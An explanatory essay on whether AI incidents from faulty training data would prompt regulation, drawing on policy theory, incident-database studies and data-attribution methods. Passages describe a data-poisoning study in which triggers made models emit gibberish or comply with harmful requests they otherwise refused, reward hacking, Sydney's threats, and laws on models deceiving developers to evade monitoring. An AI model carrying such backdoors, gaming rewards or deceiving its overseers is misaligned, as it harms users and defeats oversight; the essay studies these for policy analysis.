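# Would AI incidents caused by faulty training data be enough to bring about regulation?

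## How faulty training data causes harm, and how an accident becomes a rule

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm or nearly does. Some incidents result from faults in the training data, the examples from which a model learns its behaviour, or in training practice, meaning developers' other choices, such as what to reward, how long to train and what to test. Many people in AI policy expect governments to regulate AI after a serious enough incident, and some expect bad training to cause it. Critics doubt that disasters lead legislatures to act so reliably.

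Much depends on what "enough" means. An incident is sufficient for regulation if a rule follows regardless of other circumstances, and necessary if no rule would come without it. It may be neither, since legislatures sometimes act without an accident because a statistic has worsened for years, and some accidents don't change the law. Such an incident can still help bring about a rule, for instance when a committee has drafted a bill but lacks a few votes. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, the political scientist Birkland (2019) takes roughly this view of disasters in general: they can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but they do not create new policies by themselves.

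### How a model learns

Programmers write ordinary software as a list of instructions, but a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual design as a network of simple processing units in which every connection has a strength called a weight. In training, the model produces an answer, and an algorithm measures how far it is from the right one and shifts the weights a little to reduce the error. After very many of these corrections, the weights reflect patterns in the examples, including patterns that nobody meant to teach. Tracing a failure back to the model's training is hard partly because nobody wrote those patterns down.

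*Controllable AI* (2026) describes three stages in training a modern chatbot. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns from a huge general collection of text and acquires most of its abilities. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of demonstrations, such as questions paired with good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model has no answers to copy. It produces its own outputs, and each one receives a score, called the reward signal, which may stand for human preferences or for an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. Training looks for the weights that maximise E[R(x)], the average reward R over the outputs x that the model produces. The developers' wishes enter that expression only through R, so if R measures them badly, training will still try to maximise R.

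Developers exercise their judgement mostly at the start. Choi (2024) points out in *AI Malpractice*, a law review article on AI developers' liability, that they choose the settings and prepare the data, and the model then takes shape without their intervention. If they dislike the result, they change the settings or the data and run the process again. Many also reuse datasets compiled by others, so the company whose product fails may not be the one that made the mistake in the data.

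### Kinds of training fault

A model trained on incorrect data learns something false. For self-driving cars, workers draw boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians in road images so that the model learns to avoid them. If workers regularly skip people in wheelchairs, the model may treat a wheelchair user as background. Choi notes that scattered errors matter little in a large dataset, but systematic errors remain a problem however much data there is.

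A dataset can also be faulty because of what it leaves out, even if every entry is accurate. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) imagine a phone app that checks for early signs of skin cancer. It does very well in the developer's field tests, and millions of Americans download it. A few years later, public health researchers notice a sharp rise in late-stage skin cancer among Black patients, with thousands of extra diagnoses and hundreds of deaths. An inquiry finds that the developer had trained and tested the app mainly on data from northern Europe. Choi cites real examples of the same weakness, in facial recognition systems that perform worse on darker faces and medical datasets that overlook women.

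A developer may also train a model on data it had no right to take or use, such as photographs copied without the consent of the people in them. This harms the people whose pictures, writing or records were used, even if the model works perfectly, and the harm can be complete before anyone uses the product. Choi's category of "illegitimate" data is broader than unlawfully obtained data. It includes records of past policing that reflect discrimination, which many commentators think should not guide future policing.

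Outsiders may corrupt data on purpose, which researchers call poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write normally until the trigger appeared and produce nonsense afterwards. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size they tried, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make big models hard to poison.

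Gibberish is a mild harm, and the models were small by commercial standards. But Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, and in that case the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Ordinary testing can easily miss such a fault because the model behaves well whenever the trigger is absent.

A wrong reward can cause harm even when the training data are flawless. Arnold and Toner give the example of social media companies that set their recommendation algorithms to maximise engagement. The algorithms promoted conspiracy theories and hate speech because many users find them engaging. In a more extreme form of the problem, called reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. In one experiment, a system controlling a boat in a video game learned to set the boat on fire to earn points. Wrong rewards are a fault of training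 practice, and a law that covered only datasets would not address them.

### How an average can hide a fault

Developers test a model before release, but whether they catch a fault as large as the one in the skin cancer app often depends on which number they look at. Suppose 95% of the test cases come from group A and 5% from group B, and the model is right 99% of the time for group A and 65% of the time for group B. Its overall accuracy would be 97.3%, so developers could miss the fault unless they checked the accuracy for group B separately.

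| | Cases | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,500 | 99% | 95 |
| Group B | 500 | 65% | 175 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 97.3% | 270 |

Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.973, a respectable-sounding 97.3%, even though the model is wrong about more than a third of the people in group B. That group makes up only 5% of cases but accounts for nearly two-thirds of the mistakes.

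The average also affects what developers work on next. Raising accuracy for group A from 99% to 99.9% would add about 0.86 percentage points to the overall score. Raising it for group B from 65% to 80% would add 0.75, so a team trying to improve the overall score would work on group A. Testing each group separately exposes the problem, but somebody has to think of the group beforehand, record who belongs to it and collect enough cases. For example, a test set drawn from northern Europe might contain almost nobody with dark skin.

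### Pledges, guidance and law

Governments and companies can respond to a fault like this in several ways, only some of which amount to regulation. The loosest is a voluntary pledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of their most capable models. Official guidance is a little firmer. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invites firms to assess their own risks through its AI Risk Management Framework, but does not require them to.

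Existing law can bind AI developers. A court may apply ordinary negligence law to an AI product, or a regulator may enforce a privacy statute older than the technology. Choi argues that courts should for now hold AI developers strictly liable, so that they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. New statutes go furthest, and the best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which scales a system's legal duties to its risk. But Choi observes that even there, lawmakers left much of the detail to private standard-setting bodies. Decisions about what developers must do can therefore come years after a statute passes.

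The law can also regulate either training or use. A rule on training covers the data or methods that go into a model, while a rule on use covers where and how people may use the finished model, such as the bans that a number of municipalities have placed on facial recognition. After the skin cancer deaths, a legislature could forbid the sale of the app without a doctor's involvement. That rule on use might save lives, but the next developer could train on the same unrepresentative pictures. A duty to include all skin tones in the data, or to test accuracy on each, would address the fault itself.

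Rules on use are probably easier to write and enforce than rules on training data. Anyone can see whether a city's police force uses facial recognition, but training happens inside companies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed. So an incident caused by faulty training data may still lead to a rule that doesn't mention data.

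### How problems reach lawmakers

The standard account of why governments take up some problems and ignore others comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984 after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, a guide to research in this tradition by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, says his book has been cited more than 30,000 times.

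Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently. The problem stream holds the conditions that people want government to fix. In the policy stream, experts and officials work out proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. The streams occasionally meet in a policy window, a short period when a problem is recognised, a workable solution exists and the political mood is favourable. Some people, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, invest time and money in promoting a change, and they try to join the streams before attention moves elsewhere.

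A policy window can open because an indicator such as a death rate gets worse, or because of what Kingdon called a focusing event. He used the term loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that catch on and politicians' personal experiences. Birkland narrowed it to sudden, rare and harmful events that happen at a particular time and place, affect a definite community, and become known to policymakers and the public at the same moment. He calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell until afterwards how much attention one will get, and he looked for effects over the following two years. He tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*.

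An accident's political effect depends on more than its size. Birkland attributes much of the effect of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to its setting, because television could show oiled wildlife in what viewers thought of as untouched Alaskan wilderness. The same spill in an industrial area might have shocked far fewer people. In the Brookings Institution report *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé (2026) summarises other conditions from Birkland's research: whether the public already cared about the subject, how clear the causes and harms were, and whether organised groups were ready to act.

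Many training faults don't fit this description well. The deaths caused by the skin cancer app occur one at a time, in different cities, over several years, and the evidence is a statistical trend, which Kingdon would call an indicator. It might become an event when the inquiry reports, if journalists cover it. A crash that investigators traced to mislabelled road images would come much closer to Birkland's definition, although the cause would still need explaining.

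### From accident to lasting rule

Combining these theories with what can go wrong in training gives a rough sequence of seven steps. The skin cancer story shows where each step might fail.

1. Somebody notices the harm. No single late diagnosis looks strange, so this takes researchers who compare groups of patients over time.
2. They attribute it to AI. Doctors could just as easily blame patients for waiting too long, or unequal access to clinics.
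3. Investigators trace the failure to training, and rule out poor phone cameras or users who ignored the instructions. In the story the inquiry manages this; a real one would need the developer's records.
4. Lawmakers come to see a general problem. If they see one careless company, a lawsuit and a withdrawn product may satisfy everyone.
5. A suitable proposal is ready, preferably one that experts have already argued over.
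6. The legislature enacts it.
7. The rule survives, which means that later lawmakers do not repeal it or weaken it until it has no effect.

Public concern does not automatically carry an issue through the fourth step. Signé reports research by Schiff (2024), which found that social media discussion of AI influenced the US Congress when it was about economics but not when it was about ethics. People could easily discuss a dataset that fails a minority as an ethical issue.

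Turning a proposal into law is a separate contest. Signé describes a model by Herweg and colleagues (2015) with two windows of opportunity. In the first, a problem and a solution are combined into a proposal. In the second, politicians have to find the votes to pass it, and vetoes or party numbers can stop them. Time favours opponents of the proposal. Birkland explains that supporters try to use the alarm that follows an event, while opponents can slow things down until people begin to think about the costs.

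Real cases need not follow the order of the list. The proposal in the fifth step often exists years before the accident, and advocates then present the accident as proof that they were right. Lawmakers can also skip the third step. They can ban an app that misses cancers without knowing why it misses them, but unless they know why, they have little reason to write a rule on training.

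## Whether disasters bring regulation: the arguments and the incident records

The claim that an accident caused by bad training data will bring regulation has no single author. It is a narrow version of an older idea, that governments regulate a dangerous technology after it has hurt people, and most of the evidence for and against it concerns disasters in general. People in AI safety usually debate it in terms of warning shots, which are incidents short of the worst case that reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act.

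### Technologies that governments regulated after accidents

Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, argues from history that accidents put pressure on governments to regulate and also produce information. The weak points of complex machines are hard to see, and companies protect their designs as trade secrets, so outsiders may first learn how a technology works when investigators examine a failure.

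Two of Lupo's examples are single catastrophes. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and killed 167 people. The British government then moved responsibility for offshore safety from its Department of Energy, which also had production targets, to the Health and Safety Executive. Operators had to produce a safety case, based on risk analysis, for every offshore installation. In 1976 a small chemical plant in northern Italy exposed the people of Seveso to dioxin, and the disaster helped bring about a European directive on sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances.

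Regulation took longer for cars and aircraft. By 1966 about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Safety policy had concentrated on preventing collisions through better roads and brakes, driver education and traffic rules. From the late 1960s policymakers accepted that some crashes would still happen and expected manufacturers to protect the people inside, with seat belts and later airbags. In aviation, a United Nations agency introduced a programme in 2008 to make pilots and air traffic controllers on international flights prove their language skills. It based the programme on seven accidents between 1976 and 2001 that killed 1,460 people. Countries had until March 2011 to comply, 35 years after the earliest of those accidents.

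Even in this favourable sample, the way accidents led to rules varied a lot. Piper Alpha and Seveso fit Birkland's idea of a focusing event, but road deaths were a statistic rather than a single event, and the language rule came from a pattern that analysts found across 25 years of crashes. Lupo also chose technologies that ended up with strict rules and does not count the accidents that changed nothing, so we can't use his history to estimate how often an accident leads to a rule.

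Lupo compared AI incidents with the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and found only a loose match. Autonomous vehicles were among the systems most often involved in incidents in one database, at 8.7%, but the Commission left them off its list of high-risk uses, perhaps because the EU has separate vehicle-safety law. Another database had only 11 incidents from the justice sector, yet the proposal regulated AI in courts strictly. Lupo thinks the controversy over COMPAS may have influenced the Commission. American courts use this software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and critics accused it of racial bias. He concedes that he cannot measure how much incidents shaped the proposal.

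The pseudonymous writer lc (2022) makes a bolder prediction in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a LessWrong post. lc points out that the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island was not conclusively shown to have killed anyone, yet the rules that followed made new American reactors uneconomic. The public could blame an industry for the accident, which it can't do for a natural pandemic. If journalists could attribute millions of deaths to a big technology company's AI lab, lc expects something close to a shutdown of AI research. The response might be clumsy. lc expects a mixture like the one that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the United States fought a war in the wrong country but also built a large new security apparatus.

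That argument depends on an enormous disaster, which lc considers unlikely. One reader replied that a small disaster caused by a weaker system is more likely and might not lead to strong rules. The training faults in the previous section would mostly do harm on a much smaller scale than the argument requires.

A disaster's size may matter less than lc assumes, though. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a Dublin panel about the shocks that might lead governments to regulate AI. Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI strategist at ZoomInfo, said that the biggest event does not always lead to new rules, because timing, public pressure and media reaction also matter. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said that society has very little tolerance for harm to children, and she expected more incidents involving them to lead to more regulation. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute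 was more cautious, saying that it took whistleblowers and internal company studies to produce enough evidence for action on social media, and that a child's private conversations with a chatbot are even harder to study.

### The COVID-19 objection

Sceptics usually point to COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and it may have started with a laboratory accident. Yet the US government kept funding research that can make viruses more dangerous, and paused the riskiest projects only in May 2025. Congress also dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill. Hardly anyone makes money from this kind of virus research, so restricting it should have been much easier than restricting AI, where companies have invested enormous sums. The sceptics conclude that it would be foolish to rely on governments to restrict AI.

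One reply, from lc, is that most people saw the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural event with nobody to punish. The pandemic is also only one case, and governments' record is more mixed than the objection implies. They reacted strongly to September 11, and they dealt with the millennium computer bug and began tracking asteroids before either had caused a catastrophe.

Readers of lc's post suggested some other differences between pandemics and nuclear accidents. A country can make its own reactors safer on its own, while pandemic preparedness is harder to confine to one country. Preparedness also needs public money, whereas strict nuclear rules slow economic growth in a way voters never see. And the anti-nuclear movement was large, while hardly anyone lobbied for pandemic preparedness. AI falls somewhere in between, because a rule on training would cost the taxpayer little, but a company might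 be able to train its models in another country.

Much of the disagreement is about how much regulation people have in mind. Many of those who cite COVID-19 want governments to stop companies worldwide from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Almost any likely response to an accident would fall short of that. Requiring tests of a medical app on every skin tone would be a much smaller step for a government, and the record on pandemics is weak evidence about whether a legislature would take it.

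### Whether people would recognise a warning

The public might also fail to understand what caused an incident. Suppose that patient-monitoring software fails in several hospitals because of a fault in its training, and patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad update, while some families suspect the staff. By the time investigators find the common cause, most people have stopped following the story. Some campaigners conclude that the effect of an incident depends on the work done beforehand. They argue that people will not connect the deaths with AI unless they already know that such a failure is possible and what should follow from it.

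People seem to mind deaths caused by self-driving cars much more than deaths caused by human drivers, which suggests they may be too quick to blame machines. They might not react the same way to the hospital deaths, because a machine is obviously involved in a car crash but not in those deaths. Even if the public does blame the machine, it may not ask how the machine was trained.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern raises a more basic problem in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), arguing that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw rather than something they observe. Because nothing terrible happens in a near miss, one person may see a narrow escape where another sees proof that the danger was exaggerated. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which made threats against users. It obviously couldn't carry them out, so people found it funny, and Microsoft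 treated the problem as a bug to patch. Gwern expects most early failures to look similarly harmless, because weak systems fail in incompetent ways. Similarly, before industrial accidents, staff often get used to small faults that have no consequences, and investigators later find that those faults were warnings.

This objection is strongest against near misses, since deaths are harder to dismiss. Lawmakers can also decide in advance which near misses must be reported. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU AI Act makes companies report "serious incidents", which it defines mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, also counts it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring,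 outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report it, even if nobody was hurt. New York adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act, after an earlier version that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

A legal definition determines whether a company must file a report, but officials can still read the report and take no action. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, although older high-risk industries collect them routinely.

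### What a warning shot would need

For an incident to lead to serious restrictions on AI development, a good deal has to go right. AI governance researchers in 2026 discussed roughly these conditions:

| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible enough that it may really happen |
| Timely | It comes early enough for governments to respond |
| Visceral | People feel its impact and do not just read about it |
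| Sudden | It happens over a short period, so that society has no time to get used to it |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people already thought possible |
| Attribution | The public and officials believe that AI caused it |
| Backlash | People want less AI development as a result |
| Available response | A credible proposal is ready and has well-placed supporters |

People may fail to connect even a dramatic incident to AI or to the lab that trained it. If someone used AI to design a virus, the virus might show no trace of it. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and even about the origin of the 1918 influenza. An AI company might find incriminating conversations in its records, but it might also have deleted them or prefer to keep quiet. A careful attacker would also spread the questions over several accounts and models. If police robots hurt demonstrators, people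 may blame the police department or the robot's manufacturer without considering the lab that trained the software.

Backlash against AI fails when people blame AI for a disaster but decide they need more of it. Companies would buy AI to defend themselves after a cyberattack carried out with AI, and governments would want AI to help develop vaccines after an engineered pandemic. If a hostile country was behind the attack, people would direct most of their anger at that country. Similarly, when training data is faulty because it leaves out a group of people, the natural remedy is to collect more data about them, so a developer can answer the criticism by doing more of what its critics wanted to restrict.

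An incident that met all eight conditions would be rare. But those are the conditions for restraining the most advanced AI, and an incident that met fewer could still lead to a modest rule. Several incidents might also add up to enough pressure for regulation, even if no single one would be enough.

### Regulation without a disaster

Other people doubt that a disaster is necessary. Public concern about AI rose quickly in 2026, they point out, and job losses could create political pressure even if no system ever got out of control. Less harmful events, such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also attract attention. With earlier technologies, politicians could often wait for a disaster without risking their own lives. If they came to believe that a single AI incident could kill everyone, they would have the same reason to act early as when a rival power prepares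 for war. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had detonated one.

The main counterargument is that most people respond to things they can see and feel, so forecasts of abstract risks don't change their minds. Some who accept this still deny that deaths are necessary, since a detailed scenario or a film can also frighten people.

The European Union, California and New York have all passed AI laws without an AI disaster on the scale of Seveso or Piper Alpha. These laws are better evidence than the nuclear analogy that regulation doesn't require a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence that governments will do enough, because much of what they require is reporting and documentation.

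A third position, between waiting for a disaster and seeking regulation without one, is that preparation decides the outcome. Its supporters want to draft bills, build relationships with officials and agree in advance on what different kinds of incident would mean. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do much the same when they keep a proposal ready for a policy window. Supporters want to prepare early because a frightened government can easily choose badly. It might regulate the most careful developers and leave reckless ones elsewhere alone, or take over AI development itself and do it less safely. It might also decide that the country must build AI faster because it is so powerful. A legislature acting in a hurry will probably use whatever proposal is available, and if that proposal covers only the use of AI, the accident will not produce a rule on training.

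### A calculation with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how someone can doubt that any particular incident will bring regulation and still think regulation fairly likely. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a training fault causes serious harm, and there is a 0.8 chance that people notice the harm and attribute it to AI. If they do, there is a 0.5 chance that investigators trace it to training. If the investigators succeed, there is a 0.6 chance that lawmakers see a general problem, and if lawmakers see one, a 0.5 chance that they enact a rule on training. The chance that one incident leads to such a rule is then

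0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%.

No step looks hopeless, but the result is low. With five such incidents, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one leads to a rule is

1 − (1 − 0.12)⁵ = 1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

Real incidents would not be independent. An early one might make lawmakers more receptive to the next, or show journalists what to look for. Repeated incidents might also make people indifferent, as Gwern fears. The same obstacle, such as a hostile majority in the legislature, could keep all five from leading to regulation. The table shows how much this dependence matters.

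| Assumption about five incidents | Chance of at least one rule |
|---|---|
| Each has a 12% chance, independently | 47% |
| The chance starts at 12% and rises by 5 points after each failure | 72% |
| The chance starts at 12% and falls by 3 points after each failure | 27% |
| A 50% risk that politics blocks all five; otherwise 24% each | 37% |

In the last row, each incident still has a 12% chance on average, but the incidents tend to fail together, so each additional incident raises the overall chance by less.

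The estimate is higher if any rule counts, because lawmakers can restrict the use of a product without knowing what went wrong in its training. Dropping the 0.5 for tracing and keeping the other numbers doubles the chance that a single incident leads to regulation to 24%, and raises the chance over five independent incidents to 75%. So a person could reasonably expect AI incidents to bring regulation and still doubt that it will cover training.

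### What happens after recorded incidents

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied how people and institutions respond to AI incidents. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm or near harm involving AI. Their copy, from March 2025, had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted all the incidents by who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. They then read the 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one response, and compared similar incidents that did and did not get a response.

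The editors had meant "response" to cover official public statements by the developer or deployer. Only five of the 163 reports they tagged fitted that definition. Most of the others described what victims, campaigners or legislators did, or quoted a company spokesperson who was answering a journalist and often blamed a user or another company. In the five official statements, the companies said they intended to learn but did not really explain what they had learned or would change. One came from Microsoft, whose chatbot Tay began posting racist and sexist messages within 24 hours of its release.

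Richards and colleagues found no sign of more accountability where it was clear whom to blame. A single known organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with responses. About 80% of the incidents where neither was known involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI.

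The best-documented case began at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023, when students circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The police never recovered the pictures. Parents organised, and one 14-year-old victim started a charity and went to Washington with her mother to lobby for a law. State lawmakers promised legislation, and a Democrat and a Republican in Congress reintroduced a bill against sharing such images. New Jersey's governor signed a state law against malicious deepfakes in April 2025.

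This counts against lc's argument, which relies on the public having a company to blame. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new law in the deepfake cases because they had no other recourse. Where a company is responsible, victims can try suing it or complaining to a regulator. The public debate in the deepfake cases also largely ignored the social media companies that let people share the images anonymously.

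*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) offers another possible explanation. It compares reported risk in the six months before and after 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, including three fatal crashes. It finds no clear change and attributes this to companies' rapid reactions, such as suspending tests within days of a death. Nobody can order thousands of anonymous deepfake makers to stop. If a company's pause also calms lawmakers, legislation could be less likely when the culprit is known. This is only a guess, because the lack of a clear change could simply mean that the events had little effect.

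The deepfake finding rests on only about 14 incidents (29% of 48). The editors also tagged different things in different cases. When no developer was known, a "response" had to come from someone else, such as a parent or a legislator, so the figures are not directly comparable. They also don't show how the public would react if a known company's model killed thousands of people. The Westfield case does show that a sympathetic victim and an obvious gap in the law can prompt legislators to act without many deaths or a technical investigation. The main demand was to punish the people who make and share the images, which is a rule on use, so nobody needed to know how the image generator had been trained.

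The response to an incident also seems to depend on who is harmed. Where existing law covered harm to users, regulators could force a large technology company to respond, but elsewhere users got little response. Microsoft published a blog post about Tay, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when one of its AI systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

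*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of the responses to incidents that journalists report. It took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article for each, and used a language model to extract the responses. Of the 6,893 entries that could be classified, between 77% and 81%, depending on the database, mentioned at least one of four broad kinds of response: corrective or restrictive action, legal or regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. This total includes companies' denials and lawsuits under old statutes, so it does not show how often incidents lead to new rules. The study also did not check whether anyone carried out the reported responses.

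### Whether existing duties show up after incidents

Rules that exist on paper can make little difference when something goes wrong. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tested this in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, using 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database dated 2020 to 2026. They used keywords and other recorded details to look for signs of nine duties or recommended practices from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and the voluntary US risk management framework. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires once a high-risk system is in use. In 95%, outsiders such as journalists, users or researchers discovered the problem.

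These figures don't show that 77.1% of the companies broke the law. Many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the Act in 2024, and a company may monitor its system without any journalist mentioning it. Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 87.5% of the incidents discovered inside the company showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of those discovered outside. But they counted how an incident was discovered as one of their signs of monitoring, so part of that difference comes from the method. The internal group also included only 24 incidents.

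The choice of duties matters more to the question of training, because all nine concern systems already in use, covering matters such as monitoring, reporting, human oversight and withdrawal. The AI Act also contains requirements on data, as Lupo notes, but a news story about an accident would rarely show whether a developer had met them.

### What the databases miss

All these studies depend on journalists noticing an incident. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories. Richards and colleagues add that the AI Incident Database takes almost all its reports from English-language media and that a few editors submit a large share of them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, also warns of a bias towards large companies in the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that the databases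 over-represent sudden and alarming events and probably undercount harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

This gap is serious for training faults because many of them cause harm gradually. It is also unclear how to count such harm. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one model that fails in many separate places has caused one incident or many, and there is no agreed answer across the databases.

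The bias probably makes incidents look more likely to lead to regulation than they are. Events that interest journalists are also more likely to interest legislators, so the incidents missing from the databases have presumably led to even less regulation. Nobody has tracked a representative sample of incidents to see how many led to legislation, so the invented figures in the calculation above can't be replaced with real ones.

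News reports also rarely contain enough technical detail to show why a system failed. Richards and colleagues mention one exception, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. A researcher was able to identify 24 sources of risk in that case because public transport investigators had examined the accident and published their findings, which does not happen for most AI incidents.

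## Whether a failure can be traced to its training data

The usual test of whether training data caused a failure is whether the same model, trained on other data, would not have failed. Courts apply much the same counterfactual test in negligence cases when they ask whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did.

A small example shows how the test works. Suppose a program predicts a temperature by averaging ten past readings. Nine readings are 10 degrees, and a clerk entered the tenth as 100 by mistake. The program predicts (9 × 10 + 100) ÷ 10 = 19 degrees. Without the bad reading, it predicts 10, so that reading caused the whole 9-degree error.

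The developer's choice of method was also a cause. If the developer had used the median (the middle value when the readings are in order), the prediction would have been 10 even with the bad reading included. The clerk's slip and the developer's choice both pass the counterfactual test, because correcting either would have prevented the failure. The test can show that data was a cause, but not that it was the main cause or that the clerk deserves the blame.

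The test can miss bad data when there is more of it than it takes to cause the failure. Say two readings are 100 and eight are 10, and any prediction above 15 counts as a failure. The program predicts the average, 28. Without one of the bad readings it predicts 20, which is still a failure, so neither reading passes the test by itself. Without both, it predicts 10, which is not a failure. Investigators therefore have to consider groups of examples as well as single ones, which makes 1,023 combinations for just ten readings.

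### Why investigators can't just retrain the model

Recalculating a mean is almost instant, but training a large language model can take weeks or months. If one training run took a month and investigators suspected a million documents, retraining the model without each document in turn would take more than 80,000 years on the same machines.

Randomness in training also makes failures harder to trace. Developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the examples, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that existing methods can therefore predict only how a newly trained model would behave on average without a certain example. A court would want to know how removing that example would have changed the particular model that caused the harm. Ilyas and Engstrom make that question answerable by fixing the starting weights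 and the order of the examples, so that only the data can differ between runs. Investigators could do the same only if the developer had recorded both.

### Influence functions

Computer scientists call the search for the responsible examples data attribution, and most methods try to avoid retraining by using influence functions. These come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The idea is to take the finished model, imagine giving one training example very slightly less weight, and calculate how the model's output would shift. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the formula as

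I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is the training example under suspicion, and z′ is the output that investigators want to explain.
- L is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss on z changes as that weight moves. ∇L(z′) is the same list for the output, and ᵀ means that the formula multiplies the lists together into a single number.
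- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around the finished model's weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into the distance the weights would move.

Dividing I by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how much the loss on the output z′ would rise if the developer removed the training example z and retrained. A large positive score means the model would have been less likely to produce the output without that example.

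The formula also works on the ten temperature readings, if the loss is half the squared error and investigators estimate the change in the prediction instead of the change in its loss. The gradient for a reading is then the prediction minus the reading, which is 19 − 100 = −81 for the bad one, and H is 1. The formula estimates that removing the bad reading changes the prediction by −81 ÷ 10 = −8.1, to 10.9. The true change is −9, to 10. The estimate is a tenth too small because the formula is accurate only for tiny changes in weight, and removing one reading in ten is a large change. With a million readings, the error would be negligible.

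The formula is much harder to apply to language models. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that developers rarely train neural networks that far. Because the formula scores examples one at a time, it can also miss the combined effect of a group of examples.

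Influence functions would not have helped much with the skin cancer app described earlier. They score only the examples in the data, and the app failed because pictures of dark skin were missing. Investigators would have had to count the pictures of each skin tone, or add the missing pictures and retrain the app.

### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers test a method for tracing a model's behavior to its training data by removing some of the data, retraining, and comparing the new model with the method's prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly dropped a random 1% of the data and scored how well their method, MAGIC, predicted the order of the resulting losses, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, against about 0.25 for older methods. It scored 0.97 on a language model with 2 billion parameters, where the older methods did no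 better than chance.

MAGIC calculates the influence exactly, without approximating H, by working backwards through every step of training. This takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself for each output that investigators want to explain, which might be justified after a death if a single output were in question. But MAGIC requires a "smooth" training process, in which a small change to the data has a predictable effect, and many standard processes are not smooth. Developers can often adapt a process beforehand, but that doesn't help with a model they have already trained in the usual way. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on language models only for fine-tuning, not for the far larger pretraining stage. MAGIC's accuracy also fell when they removed as much as 20% of the data.

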